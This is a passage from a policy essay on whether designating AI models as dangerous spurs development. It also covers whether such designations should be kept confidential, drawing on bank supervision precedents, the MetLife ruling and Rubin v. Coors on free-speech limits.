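Weak duties and a highly publicized label are therefore the worst combination. If the duties barely reduce the risk, even a small increase in development makes the designation harmful, whereas if they halve it, the label would have to cause much more development to leave the public less safe.

The label might instead speed up development. If duties reduced risk by a fifth, a 25% increase in risk would cancel that reduction. On the rough assumption that risk rises in proportion to training computation, which grows fourfold a year, a 25% increase takes ln(1.25)/ln(4) ≈ 0.16 years, or about two months. A label that permanently put the whole industry two months ahead would therefore cancel the benefit of those duties.

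This calculation should count only development caused by the label, not rivals' responses to the model's abilities or to being refused access. The figure can also be negative, because compliance costs and fear of regulators may discourage some developers. Nobody has measured it for any AI designation, so the formula is most useful for showing which estimate a critic or regulator needs to produce.

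### Objections to secrecy

Confidential designations prevent the public from checking whether officials are doing their job. For example, the Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, found that the bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as its peers. Depositors and investors did not know about these warnings. The people at risk from a badly controlled AI model would include many who had never dealt with its developer.

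Secret designations can also leak. *Confidential Supervisory Information* (Smith, 2020) describes a Federal Reserve order against a former bank employee who had apparently disclosed an examination report. Leaks can also be inaccurate. The list in the Financial Times included two European banks that were not on the first official list and omitted six that were. Bostrom argued that people may infer that hidden information is valuable, so a leaked list of dangerous AI models could attract more interest than a published one.

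A regulator could reduce these problems by delaying publication instead of keeping designations secret forever. It could give the full list to legislators and independent auditors immediately, then publish it with reasons a year later, when most of the models would have lost their commercial appeal. It would still have to warn the public right away about any danger they could act on. The EU would probably need to amend the AI Act to allow this delay, because the Act requires an up-to-date public list, with exceptions only for confidential business information and intellectual property.

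A developer can still get a fair hearing if its designation is confidential. The *MetLife Ruling* (2016) gave the company and the council a week to propose which parts of Judge Collyer's opinion should stay sealed, and the court published the opinion soon afterwards. A court could review a confidential AI designation in the same way, though other developers would learn less from the case if much of the reasoning stayed secret.

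### Free speech and the case for doing nothing

A ban on mentioning a designation would be harder to defend in the United States. In 1935 Congress prohibited brewers from printing alcohol content on beer labels, partly to stop them from competing on strength. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1995, in *Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co.* It accepted that the government had a substantial interest in preventing such "strength wars", but found that the ban did not directly serve this aim, because brewers could advertise the strength of their beer in much of the country and the rules for wine and spirits were different.

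A law that barred developers from mentioning a training threshold but let them publish every test score would have much the same weakness. A rule modelled on the securities laws has better prospects, since American courts do not protect misleading advertisements. The government can also keep its own reports confidential, as it does with bank examinations, but that would not justify suppressing a developer's own tests. European law generally gives regulators more room to restrict advertising.

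Companies have resisted official labels and limits that might make their products look powerful. MetLife went to court to lose its designation, European banks seem to have lowered their scores, and computer makers lobbied for higher export limits. They would have had less reason to do so if the label were so valuable. Their behavior would make it less convincing for a company to argue against all regulation on the grounds that every safety rule makes its product look powerful, encourages its rivals and therefore does more harm than good.

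AI models would still carry danger labels without an official one, because OpenAI and Anthropic already rate their own models, and both gain from the attention. If regulators withdrew, buyers would hear about danger mainly from the sellers, and nobody outside the companies could enforce the precautions. Anyone who wants to repeal a duty because its label makes a model more desirable should first explain why a less public designation with the same duty would not be enough.
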